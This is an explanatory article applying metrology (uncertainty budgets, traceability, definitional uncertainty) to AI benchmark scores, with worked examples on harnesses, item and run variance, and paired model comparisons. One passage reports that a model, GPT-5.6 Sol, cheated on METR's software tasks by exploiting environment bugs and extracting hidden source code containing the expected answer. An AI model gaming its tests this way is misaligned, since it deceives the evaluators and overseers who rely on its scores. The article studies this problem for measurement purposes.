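# Measurement uncertainty and metrological traceability for AI benchmark scores

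## What are an uncertainty budget and a traceability chain?

An uncertainty budget is a table that lists every source of uncertainty in a measurement, along with its size, the method used to evaluate it and its contribution to the result. A traceability chain is a series of calibrations that connects the measurement to a reference other people share. In metrology, the science of measurement, a reported value such as 71.4 kg needs a statement of its uncertainty, supported by the budget, and a traceability chain before others rely on it. An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks used to test an AI model, and its score is most often the percentage the model got right. Benchmark scores usually come with neither a full uncertainty budget nor a traceability chain.

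Both ideas grew up around physical measurement, and a simple weighing is enough to explain them.

### The uncertainty of a weighing

In 1977 the Comité International des Poids et Mesures, the highest authority in metrology, recognised that laboratories had no common way of expressing uncertainty. It asked the Bureau International des Poids et Mesures (BIPM) to address this, and the BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. By early 1979, 21 had replied. Almost all wanted an agreed procedure, but they did not agree on which one. The guide that eventually provided a common procedure appeared in the 1990s. Its current text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose members include the BIPM and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Metrologists know it by its subtitle, the Guide to the Expression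 of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM.

The procedure starts from the measurand, which is the quantity to be measured, together with the conditions that define it. Greater accuracy requires specifying more conditions. Measuring the length of a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre requires specifying the temperature and pressure, because both change the bar's length. Those changes are too small to matter if the length is only needed to the nearest millimetre. If the specification still allows several values, their spread, called the definitional uncertainty, is part of the total uncertainty no matter how good the measurement is.

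Next comes a measurement model, an equation that links the measurand $y$ to everything it depends on:

$$y = f(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

The inputs $x_i$ include instrument readings, but also corrections and any values that come from outside, such as those on a certificate. Suppose a technician weighs an object once on a laboratory balance and the display shows 250.4 g. The certificate from the balance's last calibration gives a correction of −0.2 g, because the balance reads slightly high. The model is then

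$$m = r + d + b$$

where $r$ is the reading, $d$ is the rounding error of the display (best estimate zero) and $b$ is the correction. The estimate of the mass is 250.2 g. (The reading and the correction are invented for illustration, like the uncertainties below.)

Each input has a standard uncertainty, which is its uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. JCGM distinguishes two ways of evaluating it. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations. Here, the technician had earlier weighed one object many times with the display set to a finer step, and the readings had a standard deviation of 0.03 g. This is the standard uncertainty of a single reading due to repeatability. For the average of $n$ independent readings, it would be $0.03/\sqrt{n}$ g.

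A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as limits, specifications, certificates or expert judgement. The display moves in steps of 0.1 g, so the unrounded value could lie anywhere within 0.05 g of the figure shown, and there is no reason to think any value in that range is more likely than another. A flat distribution of half-width $a$ has standard deviation $a/\sqrt{3}$, which here is $0.05/\sqrt{3} = 0.029$ g. For the correction, the calibration laboratory reports an uncertainty of 0.06 g on the certificate and notes that this is two standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.03 g.

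According to JCGM, the labels Type A and Type B refer only to the method of evaluation, not to whether an effect is random or systematic. A Type B figure can be as reliable as a Type A figure, especially when the Type A figure comes from few observations. A standard deviation estimated from 10 normally distributed readings has an uncertainty of about 24%, and one from 50 readings about 10%. JCGM also warns against counting the same effect twice. If the technician had taken the repeated readings on the coarse display, their scatter would already include some of the rounding, and adding the full 0.029 g would overstate the total.

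To combine the inputs, one needs to know how strongly each affects the result. The sensitivity coefficient $c_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$ is the change in $y$ per unit change in $x_i$. In the weighing every coefficient is 1. In other models they differ: electrical power goes with the square of voltage, so a 1% uncertainty in the voltage becomes a 2% uncertainty in the power. The combined standard uncertainty $u_c(y)$ then follows from

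$$u_c^2(y) = \sum_{i} c_i^2\, u^2(x_i) \; + \; 2\sum_{i<j} c_i c_j\, u(x_i, x_j)$$

The first sum is the root-sum-of-squares rule: square the contributions, add them, take the root. The second contains the covariances $u(x_i, x_j)$, which are zero when the inputs are independent, as they are here. The budget for the weighing looks like this:

| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Share of variance |
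|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Type A, earlier repeated weighings | 0.030 g | 34% |
| Display step of 0.1 g | Type B, flat distribution | 0.029 g | 32% |
| Calibration correction | Type B, certificate (0.06 g at k = 2) | 0.030 g | 34% |
| **Combined** | | **0.051 g** | |

Many users want an interval rather than a standard deviation, so the technician multiplies the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor $k$ to get the expanded uncertainty. With $k = 2$ that is 0.10 g, and the technician can report (250.20 ± 0.10) g. This interval has a level of confidence of about 95% if the distribution is roughly normal and the standard uncertainty is based on enough data. JCGM requires the reporter to state $k$ so that the next person can divide the expanded uncertainty by it and use the result in their own budget, as the technician did with the certificate.

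The table is more useful than the final figure alone because it shows which sources of uncertainty to reduce. Even a perfectly repeatable balance would leave a combined uncertainty of 0.042 g, so a technician who needs much less than 0.05 g would need a finer display or a better calibration before repeating the weighing.

Leaving out the covariance term can make the combined uncertainty much too small. In one of JCGM's examples, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. If the ten errors were independent, the uncertainty of the total resistance would be 0.32 ohm. But all ten resistors share the standard's error, so their uncertainties add directly, to 1 ohm.

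JCGM also assumes that whoever reports a result has corrected it for every systematic effect that they recognise and that is large enough to matter, which is important for benchmarks. The budget includes the uncertainty of the correction but not the effect itself. JCGM advises against leaving out a known correction and widening the interval to compensate, except in very special circumstances. Without the −0.2 g correction, the technician would have reported a value that is off by twice the expanded uncertainty, and no number of repeat weighings would have revealed the error.

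A budget also cannot cover an effect that nobody has recognised or a mistake in copying a number. JCGM acknowledges that the guide is no substitute for "critical thinking, intellectual honesty and professional skill".

### From the balance up to the kilogram

The certificate was the one line of the budget that the technician took on trust. The figures on it came from a calibration, in which a laboratory establishes how an instrument's readings relate to values supplied by a measurement standard. For a balance the standard is a weight of known mass. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025), a paper from the Measurement Standards Laboratory of New Zealand, sets out the algebra. With the standard on the pan, the balance shows

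$$x_{cal} = M_{std} + O + E$$

where $M_{std}$ is the actual mass of the standard, $O$ the constant offset of the balance and $E$ a random error. The laboratory estimates the offset by subtracting the standard's assigned value, $m_{std}$, from the reading. Nobody knows $M_{std}$ exactly, though, so any error in the assigned value ends up in the estimated offset, and from there in every later weighing on that balance.

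The laboratory got the assigned value from somebody else, who had compared the weight with a better standard, which had itself been calibrated against a better one, and so on up to a primary standard. A national metrology institute uses the primary standard to realise the kilogram, which has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant since 2019. Each calibration on the way down adds uncertainty, so the uncertainties are far smaller higher up the chain. JCGM's example of a certificate for a one-kilogram steel standard works out to a standard uncertainty of 80 micrograms, and the 0.03 g on the technician's balance is 375 times as large.

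Metrologists call this connection metrological traceability. Entry 2.41 of JCGM's International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) defines it as the property of a measurement result by which one can relate the result to a reference "through a documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the measurement uncertainty. According to the entry's notes, the reference can be a unit like the kilogram, a measurement procedure or a measurement standard. Scientific definitions don't usually require documentation, but this one does so that outsiders can audit the chain.

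Only measurement results can be traceable, according to *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021), which therefore rejects phrases such as "traceable thermometer" and "traceable laboratory". Sending an instrument for calibration to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national metrology institute of the United States, does not make the results obtained with it traceable. To support a claim of traceability, the person who provides a result must define the property measured, describe the measuring system, give the value with its uncertainty, and specify the reference as it was when the system was compared with it. They also need a programme of checks on the system and the reference. The user of the result must judge whether this evidence supports the claim.

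A traceable result can still be too uncertain for its intended use. The technician's ±0.10 g is small enough for posting a parcel but too large for measuring out 0.05 g of a drug, though the traceability chain is equally sound in both cases. Possolo and colleagues explain that traceability sets no limit on the size of the uncertainty, though fitness for purpose usually requires one.

The choice of reference also changes the size of the uncertainty. JCGM gives the example of an electronic voltage standard, from before the 2019 revision of the units. Its voltage had a relative uncertainty of 2 × 10⁻⁸ when expressed relative to an agreed conventional value. When expressed in volts, the relative uncertainty was twenty times larger because it included the uncertainty in the link between the conventional value and the volt. The smaller figure was correct, but for a different measurand, a ratio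 to the agreed value.

Comparisons can bypass part of the chain. If the technician weighs two objects on the same balance and subtracts one reading from the other, the offset cancels, along with any error inherited from the standard. For the example balance, the uncertainty of the difference is 0.059 g, compared with 0.073 g if the two weighings were treated as independent. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* explains that a traceable standard seems unnecessary for differences because the model of the balance is very simple, with one offset that is the same for every load. Claims that one AI model beats another on the same benchmark rely on a similar assumption, that whatever is wrong with the benchmark affects both AI models equally.

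### How a benchmark score comes about

The NIST definition of measurement that Possolo and colleagues quote covers computational processes and the properties of virtual objects, provided that a comparison is made with a standard and the uncertainty is evaluated. The GUM is mainly concerned with well-defined physical quantities that have an essentially unique value. But its arithmetic requires only a measurement model and standard uncertainties for the inputs, and one can look for both in a benchmark run.

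A run begins with an item, which is one question or task, such as a multiple-choice chemistry question or a software fault to repair. The benchmark's developers wrote or collected perhaps a few hundred items out of the many they could have chosen. A different few hundred of the same kind would have been a little easier or harder and would have given a different score.

Evaluation software then turns the item into a prompt, the text that the model receives. It adds instructions, a required answer format and sometimes a few solved examples. Two evaluators running nominally the same benchmark can word these additions differently or list the answer options in a different order.

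A scaffold is the code, tools and context management that surround the model while it attempts a task. It may do almost nothing for a multiple-choice question. For the software task, it lets the model open files and run commands, selects which earlier steps to keep when the record grows too long, and ends the attempt after a set time or number of steps. The same model may fail a task with one scaffold and succeed with another.

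The model's output varies even when all of this stays fixed. A language model produces text in small pieces, and the software usually picks each piece at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The hardware and software that run the model can also change the result.

A grader decides whether the output is correct. It may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a person or a second model. Keys contain mistakes, tests can reject a valid solution that their author did not foresee, and human and model graders sometimes disagree about the same answer.

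Last comes the average. In the simplest case each item counts 1 or 0 and the score is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the mark for item $i$. Even here the evaluator has choices to make, such as how to count an attempt that ran out of time, or whether a model with five tries gets credit for its average or its best.

Like the 250.4 g on the display in the weighing example, $\bar{s}$ is a reading that still needs corrections and an uncertainty budget. Evaluators can estimate much of the variation with Type A methods, by changing the prompt or the grader, rerunning the benchmark and measuring how far the score moves. But an error bar computed only from repeated runs with everything else fixed reflects little besides the randomness of the output, much as repeated weighings covered only one of the three lines in the technician's budget.

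Two further effects push a score in a particular direction. If the evaluators put too little effort into drawing out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, the score will be too low as a measure of what the model can do. If the model's training data included the items or their answers, which is called contamination, the score will tend to be too high. Under the GUM, anyone who recognises such an effect should correct for it, which requires knowing roughly how large it is. The calibration certificate is even harder to match, because the run described here has no equivalent of the weight on the pan, whose value someone else had already established.

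### Early calls for a metrology of AI

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) treated benchmarks as measuring instruments. It pointed out that researchers routinely compared two systems on a dataset without reporting whether the dataset could detect the difference between them. Welty and colleagues wanted every benchmark to come with its precision (how much repeated measurements vary) and its resolution (the smallest change it can register). They worked through the example of WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity, and likened the collected ratings to the original metre rod.

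In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) called for "model metrology" as a discipline separate from the community that builds the models, just as microscope making became a specialism apart from biology. They worried mainly that benchmark scores do not predict how a system will perform in use, so they asked for freshly generated tests tailored to a concrete task, and said less about uncertainty statements.

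Perrier published another proposal for a metrology of AI in 2025. That year, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a research agenda that grew out of a conference of AI safety researchers in Singapore, included a section on metrology in its plans for risk assessment.

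## What quantity does a benchmark score measure?

An uncertainty budget starts from a defined measurand, and a percentage alone does not identify one. Suppose a model answers 142 of a benchmark's 200 chemistry questions correctly, scoring 71%. That score could estimate the model's expected accuracy on these 200 questions under this exact procedure, or its accuracy over all questions of the same kind. It could also indicate an underlying ability in chemistry that the developers wanted the questions to measure. Each of these three measurands needs a different uncertainty budget.

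### Three measurands for one number

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report with the number AI 800-3, separate accuracy on the questions at hand from accuracy on questions of the same kind. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gets item $i$ right under the given procedure, then

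$$\text{benchmark accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{generalized accuracy} = \mathrm{E}[p_i]$$

where the expectation runs over the whole population of similar items.

For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator only has to estimate the $p_i$ of the items in the benchmark. If the chemistry model gives the same answers every time, each $p_i$ is 0 or 1, and a single run is enough to determine them all. Benchmark accuracy is then 71%, with no sampling uncertainty. The estimate of generalized accuracy from the same run still has a standard uncertainty of about 3.2 percentage points, because a different 200 questions would have produced a different score, and running the same 200 again would not reduce that uncertainty.

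Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The confidence intervals were wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Whether the results support a claim that one model beats another can therefore depend on which accuracy is measured.

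Generalized accuracy also requires the items to be a fair sample of some population. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from machine learning and language processing conferences, with the help of 29 experts. Only 17.1% drew at least some of their items at random from a defined set of tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's accuracy on them would not predict its accuracy on similar problems with larger numbers.

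An underlying ability is further removed from the score, since nobody can observe it directly. Evaluators infer it with a statistical model, often one from item response theory, which comes from the testing of people. In a simple version,

$$p_i = \sigma(a_i\theta - b_i)$$

where $\theta$ is the ability, $b_i$ the difficulty of the item, $a_i$ how strongly success on the item depends on the ability, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. The evaluator has to estimate all of these and also defend the equation. (Whether $\theta$ is a quantity in the metrological sense at all is a separate dispute.)

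The choice of equation can change the conclusion. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, applied four theories of capability to seven open-source models on eight tasks. The theories ranged from a plain average of correct answers to a network of linked skills. The average and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model with the same accuracy on two tasks had a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions. Estimates of social reasoning also rose markedly when the theory allowed for a lack of world knowledge to explain some of the errors on film recommendations.

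### Definitional uncertainty

Even benchmark accuracy, the narrowest of these measurands, has a definite value only if the evaluator fully specifies the procedure. Any detail left open adds definitional uncertainty, as an unstated temperature does for the length of a steel bar. According to JCGM's vocabulary entry for *true quantity value*, no definition is complete, so each is consistent with a set of true values rather than a single one. Two results from 2026 show how wide that set can be for an AI model.

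ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. Its score compares the model's efficiency with people's, measured by number of actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, obtained in September 2026 with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

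These two figures also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results make it possible to separate the two influences:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
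| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Across the six effort settings, the score varies by only 3.2 points with the Provider Adapter but by 45.2 points with the Standard harness. A definition that names the scaffold but omits the effort setting is therefore nearly complete for the Provider Adapter, but not for the Standard harness.

Now take the vaguer measurand "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3". If every value between 62.7% and 99.9% is equally consistent with it, the Type B rule for a flat distribution gives a definitional uncertainty of $37.2/(2\sqrt{3}) = 10.7$ points. Suppose also that repeated runs under one scaffold scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure). After $N$ runs the combined standard uncertainty is

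$$u = \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{N} + 10.7^2}$$

which is 10.9 points for one run and 10.7 for a hundred. Repetition shrinks only the first term, because no number of runs with one scaffold reveals what the model would score with the other. Specifying the scaffold and the effort in the definition removes the second term.

In the other case the missing detail was a scoring rule. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and reports a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task,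 GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

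More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the interval around each value, but they would not close the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours. Under the usual rule, the measurand is the length of task that the model completes half the time by permitted means. If cheating counts as success, the measurand is the length of task that the model passes half the time by any means. METR also had problems that did not come from the definition. Evaluators can fail to detect cheating, discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Better detection and more long tasks would help with these problems.

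### What a fuller definition costs

Defining the measurand for a metal rod as "length at 20 °C" can reduce the uncertainty, but *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) points out that someone then has to measure the temperature and control or correct for it. Temperature becomes a measurand too, and other influences may affect its value.

An AI evaluator has more to specify. The framework in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the system version, means of access, settings, any tools, the limit on tokens or queries, the prompting method, the evaluator and the metric. Fixing all of these leaves little definitional uncertainty in the measurand, but the result then applies directly only to people who use the model in the same way. A firm that runs Astra with its own tools and a tight token limit cannot find its expected score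 in either column of the ARC Prize table.

Developers and evaluators may also disagree about which procedure to fix. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories. OpenAI recommended evaluating with these settings because they best match how people use its products. ARC Prize now plans to report results with both scaffolds because it sees them as answering different questions. It uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it.

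### Construct validity

Fully specifying a benchmark's procedure does not establish what its score is evidence of. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure, such as reasoning. Jo and Wilson argue that treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. A single question in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of understanding and reasoning, may draw on factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning. If the theory is unstated, it is unclear which of these abilities has improved when the score rises.

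In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the articles defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) of the articles presented evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure the concepts they are labelled with. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight with saturated scores or formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more closely than a reasoning benchmark agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the format of the questions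 and scoring predicted agreement better than the named concept did.

The accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that one cannot tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

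The evidence on reasoning and knowledge is weaker than it looks, because a single general ability could drive performance on both kinds of benchmark and make them hard to distinguish. Desai and colleagues did not remove that effect. They also note that safety benchmarks may agree poorly because the concepts they measure have several dimensions, which need not mean the measurement is poor. The BBQ result is more secure because an earlier analysis of different data raised the same suspicion. A developer could measure a model's BBQ accuracy to a tenth of a point without learning how biased the model is.

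### Reporting the procedure and nothing more

An evaluator can avoid the problem by making no claim about ability. Metrologists already work with procedure-defined quantities, which exist only as the outcome of a specified procedure. To measure indentation hardness, for example, a technician presses a hard tip into a metal with a set force and measures the dent. The GUM includes hardness among its worked examples. ARC Prize could likewise report only that Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's semi-private games with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Such a result can have a complete uncertainty budget without any theory of capability.

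Jo and Wilson discuss the related view that benchmarks are engineering heuristics whose simplicity helps developers work quickly. They accept this use but reply that it still commits evaluators to assumptions about which variation is meaningful and which is noise. A procedure-defined score partly meets their objection, because the evaluator has to write down what the procedure fixes and what may vary. People can still use the score outside its original context, which Jo and Wilson say happens frequently.

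Mari explains why such a restriction is hard to keep to. Engineers who measure the diameter of a slightly uneven bore at several positions get several values. If the operation defined the measurand, they would have to say that the bore has several diameters. Instead, they say that its diameter is incompletely defined, because people expect a property to mean the same thing from one operation to the next. Mari accepts conventional definitions if they have a practical basis. For example, one can define a cylinder's internal diameter as the smallest distance across it and a piston's external diameter as the largest, so that the piston will pass through if the cylinder's value is greater. By that standard, a benchmark procedure is worth agreeing on when its results predict something outside the benchmark.

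Reactions to the ARC-AGI-3 and METR results suggest that many users of scores do not accept the restriction. The technology news site TNW reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. The passage giving the 99.9% in the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement did not name the harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explained METR's rules on cheating, but also converted the 270 hours into "nearly seven full-time human work weeks".

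Some readers are more careful, such as the blogger Simon Willison, who reported both of Astra's scores along with their scaffolds. A few prominent cases also cannot show how common either habit is. But the organisations that produce the scores also want them to measure more than the outcome of a procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% was correct as the outcome of the official procedure. OpenAI objected because it believed that the scaffold caused much of the model's confusion, an objection that matters only if people read the score as a measure of the model. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but it says its benchmarks aim to measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI.

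METR had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, even without a robust time horizon. It concluded that the model could not, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) makes the general point that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and care little about its result on any particular mathematics benchmark.

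An evaluator can keep the narrow definition and still serve these users by first reporting the procedure-defined score with its own uncertainty budget, then making any broader claims separately. A claim about similar questions or an underlying ability concerns a different measurand, and its budget must also include uncertainty from the choice of items and from the theory that connects the answers to the ability.

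## How much uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and from repeated runs?

If a claim is about a model's performance on similar questions, its uncertainty budget needs an entry for the choice of questions. Almost any claim also needs an entry for the randomness of the model's output. These are the two best understood sources of uncertainty in a benchmark score, because evaluators can estimate both from the marks alone, using Type A methods. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out most of the formulas that AI evaluators now use for this, all of them long familiar in other sciences.

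### Item variance and run variance

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ items and the evaluator runs each one $R$ times. As before, $p_i$ is the probability that the model gets item $i$ right. Let $\mu$ be the average of $p_i$ over the whole population of similar items, which is the generalized accuracy. The mark for item $i$ on run $r$ is then

$$s_{ir} = \mu + (p_i - \mu) + e_{ir}$$

The middle term is how much easier or harder the item is than average, and it stays the same on every run. The last term, $e_{ir}$, is the luck of a single run. The variance of $p_i$ across items is the between-item variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the within-item variance $\sigma_w^2$. The mean score averages over $n$ independent item terms but $nR$ independent run terms, so for generalized accuracy

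$$u^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right)$$

For benchmark accuracy, the difficulty of these particular items is part of the measurand and causes no error, which leaves only the run term:

$$u^2 = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nR}$$

Take a model that scores 80% on 198 items, with a between-item variance of 0.12 and a within-item variance of 0.04. (The split is invented, but for right-or-wrong marks the two must add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.) The standard uncertainties, in percentage points, are:

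| Runs per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| unlimited | 2.5 | 0 |

Running each item ten times instead of once reduces the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy by a factor of more than three, but barely changes the uncertainty of generalized accuracy. An evaluator could reach the same 2.5-point uncertainty in generalized accuracy by running 256 items once each, instead of running the original 198 items ten times (1,980 runs).

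In practice the evaluator has to estimate the variances. For generalized accuracy it is enough to take the standard deviation of the item averages and divide it by $\sqrt{n}$, which works even with a single run. Benchmark accuracy needs at least two runs per item, because one right answer does not reveal whether the item was easy or the model was lucky. If $\hat p_i$ is the share of runs on which the model got item $i$ right, the estimates are

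$$\hat\sigma_w^2 = \frac{R}{n(R-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat p_i - \hat p_i^2\right) \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma_b^2 = s^2(\hat p) - \frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{R}$$

where $s^2(\hat p)$ is the variance of the item averages. NIST warns that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the marks divided by $\sqrt{n}$, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example they would be twice as wide as they should be.

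Miller advises against trying to remove the run variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of text is. Suppose that on a set of true/false questions the values of $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-item variance is then 1/12 and the within-item variance 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every $p_i$ above one half becomes 1 and the others become 0. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples to 1/4. The score from a single run is therefore as uncertain as before, and repeating the run no longer reduces that uncertainty. If the values had been spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, setting the temperature to zero would also have raised the expected score from 67% to 75%.

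Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off between run variance and item variance on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark. Run variance dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item variance at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. For single-letter answers, Miller suggests it is better to read the probability of the correct letter directly from the model, which removes the run variance without changing the model's behaviour.

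### How much repetition helps in practice

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They ran 16 models five times on each problem with each of two prompts, and LeetCode's judge marked the resulting 15,840 programs.

They report the intraclass correlation, which is the between-item share of the variance of a single mark:

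$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

With the more detailed prompt, the correlation ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo, with a median of 0.74. These figures exclude two models whose settings Zhou and colleagues could not hold constant or control. The 198-item example, at 0.75, is close to this median. The correlations are high because most problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

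Repeating runs can reduce the variance of a generalized accuracy by a factor of at most $1 + \sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$, however many runs are added. This maximum factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across models, with a median of 1.34. Since the width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, repetition could narrow the intervals by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for any model.

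It is also a mistake to treat repeated runs on the same problem as independent observations. GPT-4.1 had 495 marks with the detailed prompt, and treating them all as independent gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. Zhou and colleagues found that the interval should be 18.2 points wide for generalized accuracy and 4.1 points wide for benchmark accuracy, so the pooled interval is about half as wide as it should be for the first and twice as wide for the second. The five marks for one problem share that problem's difficulty, much as the ten resistors in JCGM's example shared the error of one standard.

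The case for repetition is stronger when items are expensive. If a new item costs $c_p$ and a run costs $c_g$, the number of runs per item that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

On the LeetCode problems, repeated runs become worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs whatever the relative cost, which is enough for a rough estimate of the two variances.

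These numbers come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would raise the ceiling. In an engineering post on MMLU-Pro, the job-search company Indeed estimated intraclass correlations from about 0 to 0.9 for the difference between answering with and without step-by-step reasoning. The post also shows how repeated runs can accidentally change the measurand. If a model is right 70% of the time on every two-option question, the majority answer of three runs is right about 78% of the time, so scoring majority answers no longer measures the accuracy of a single answer.

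### Comparing two models on the same items

Many evaluators want to know whether one model is better than another, and here repetition is much more useful. Two models that answer the same items face the same difficulties, and part of this shared effect cancels in the difference, as the offset of the balance did when the technician subtracted two weighings. Miller recommends computing the difference item by item. For models A and B, the variance of the difference in mean score is

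$$u^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{b,A}^2 + \sigma_{b,B}^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B) + \frac{\sigma_{w,A}^2 + \sigma_{w,B}^2}{R}\right)$$

where the covariance measures how far the two models find the same items easy. Suppose both models have the variances of the 198-item example and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across items (also invented). The standard uncertainty of the difference, in points, is then:

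| | 1 run per item | 10 runs per item |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Same items, paired | 2.3 | 1.3 |

If the two models were each run once on different items, model A would need a lead of about 8 points for the 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero. A lead of 2.5 points would be enough if both were run ten times on the same items. Pairing the items removes most of the item variance and leaves run variance as the largest remaining part, which repeated runs reduce.

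Real models seem to behave this way. Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that run variance typically exceeds item variance in paired comparisons. HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, can detect a difference of about 11 points between two unpaired models near 50% accuracy. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues because the low ceiling on LeetCode applies to the score of one model, while Wang's gains apply to differences between models.

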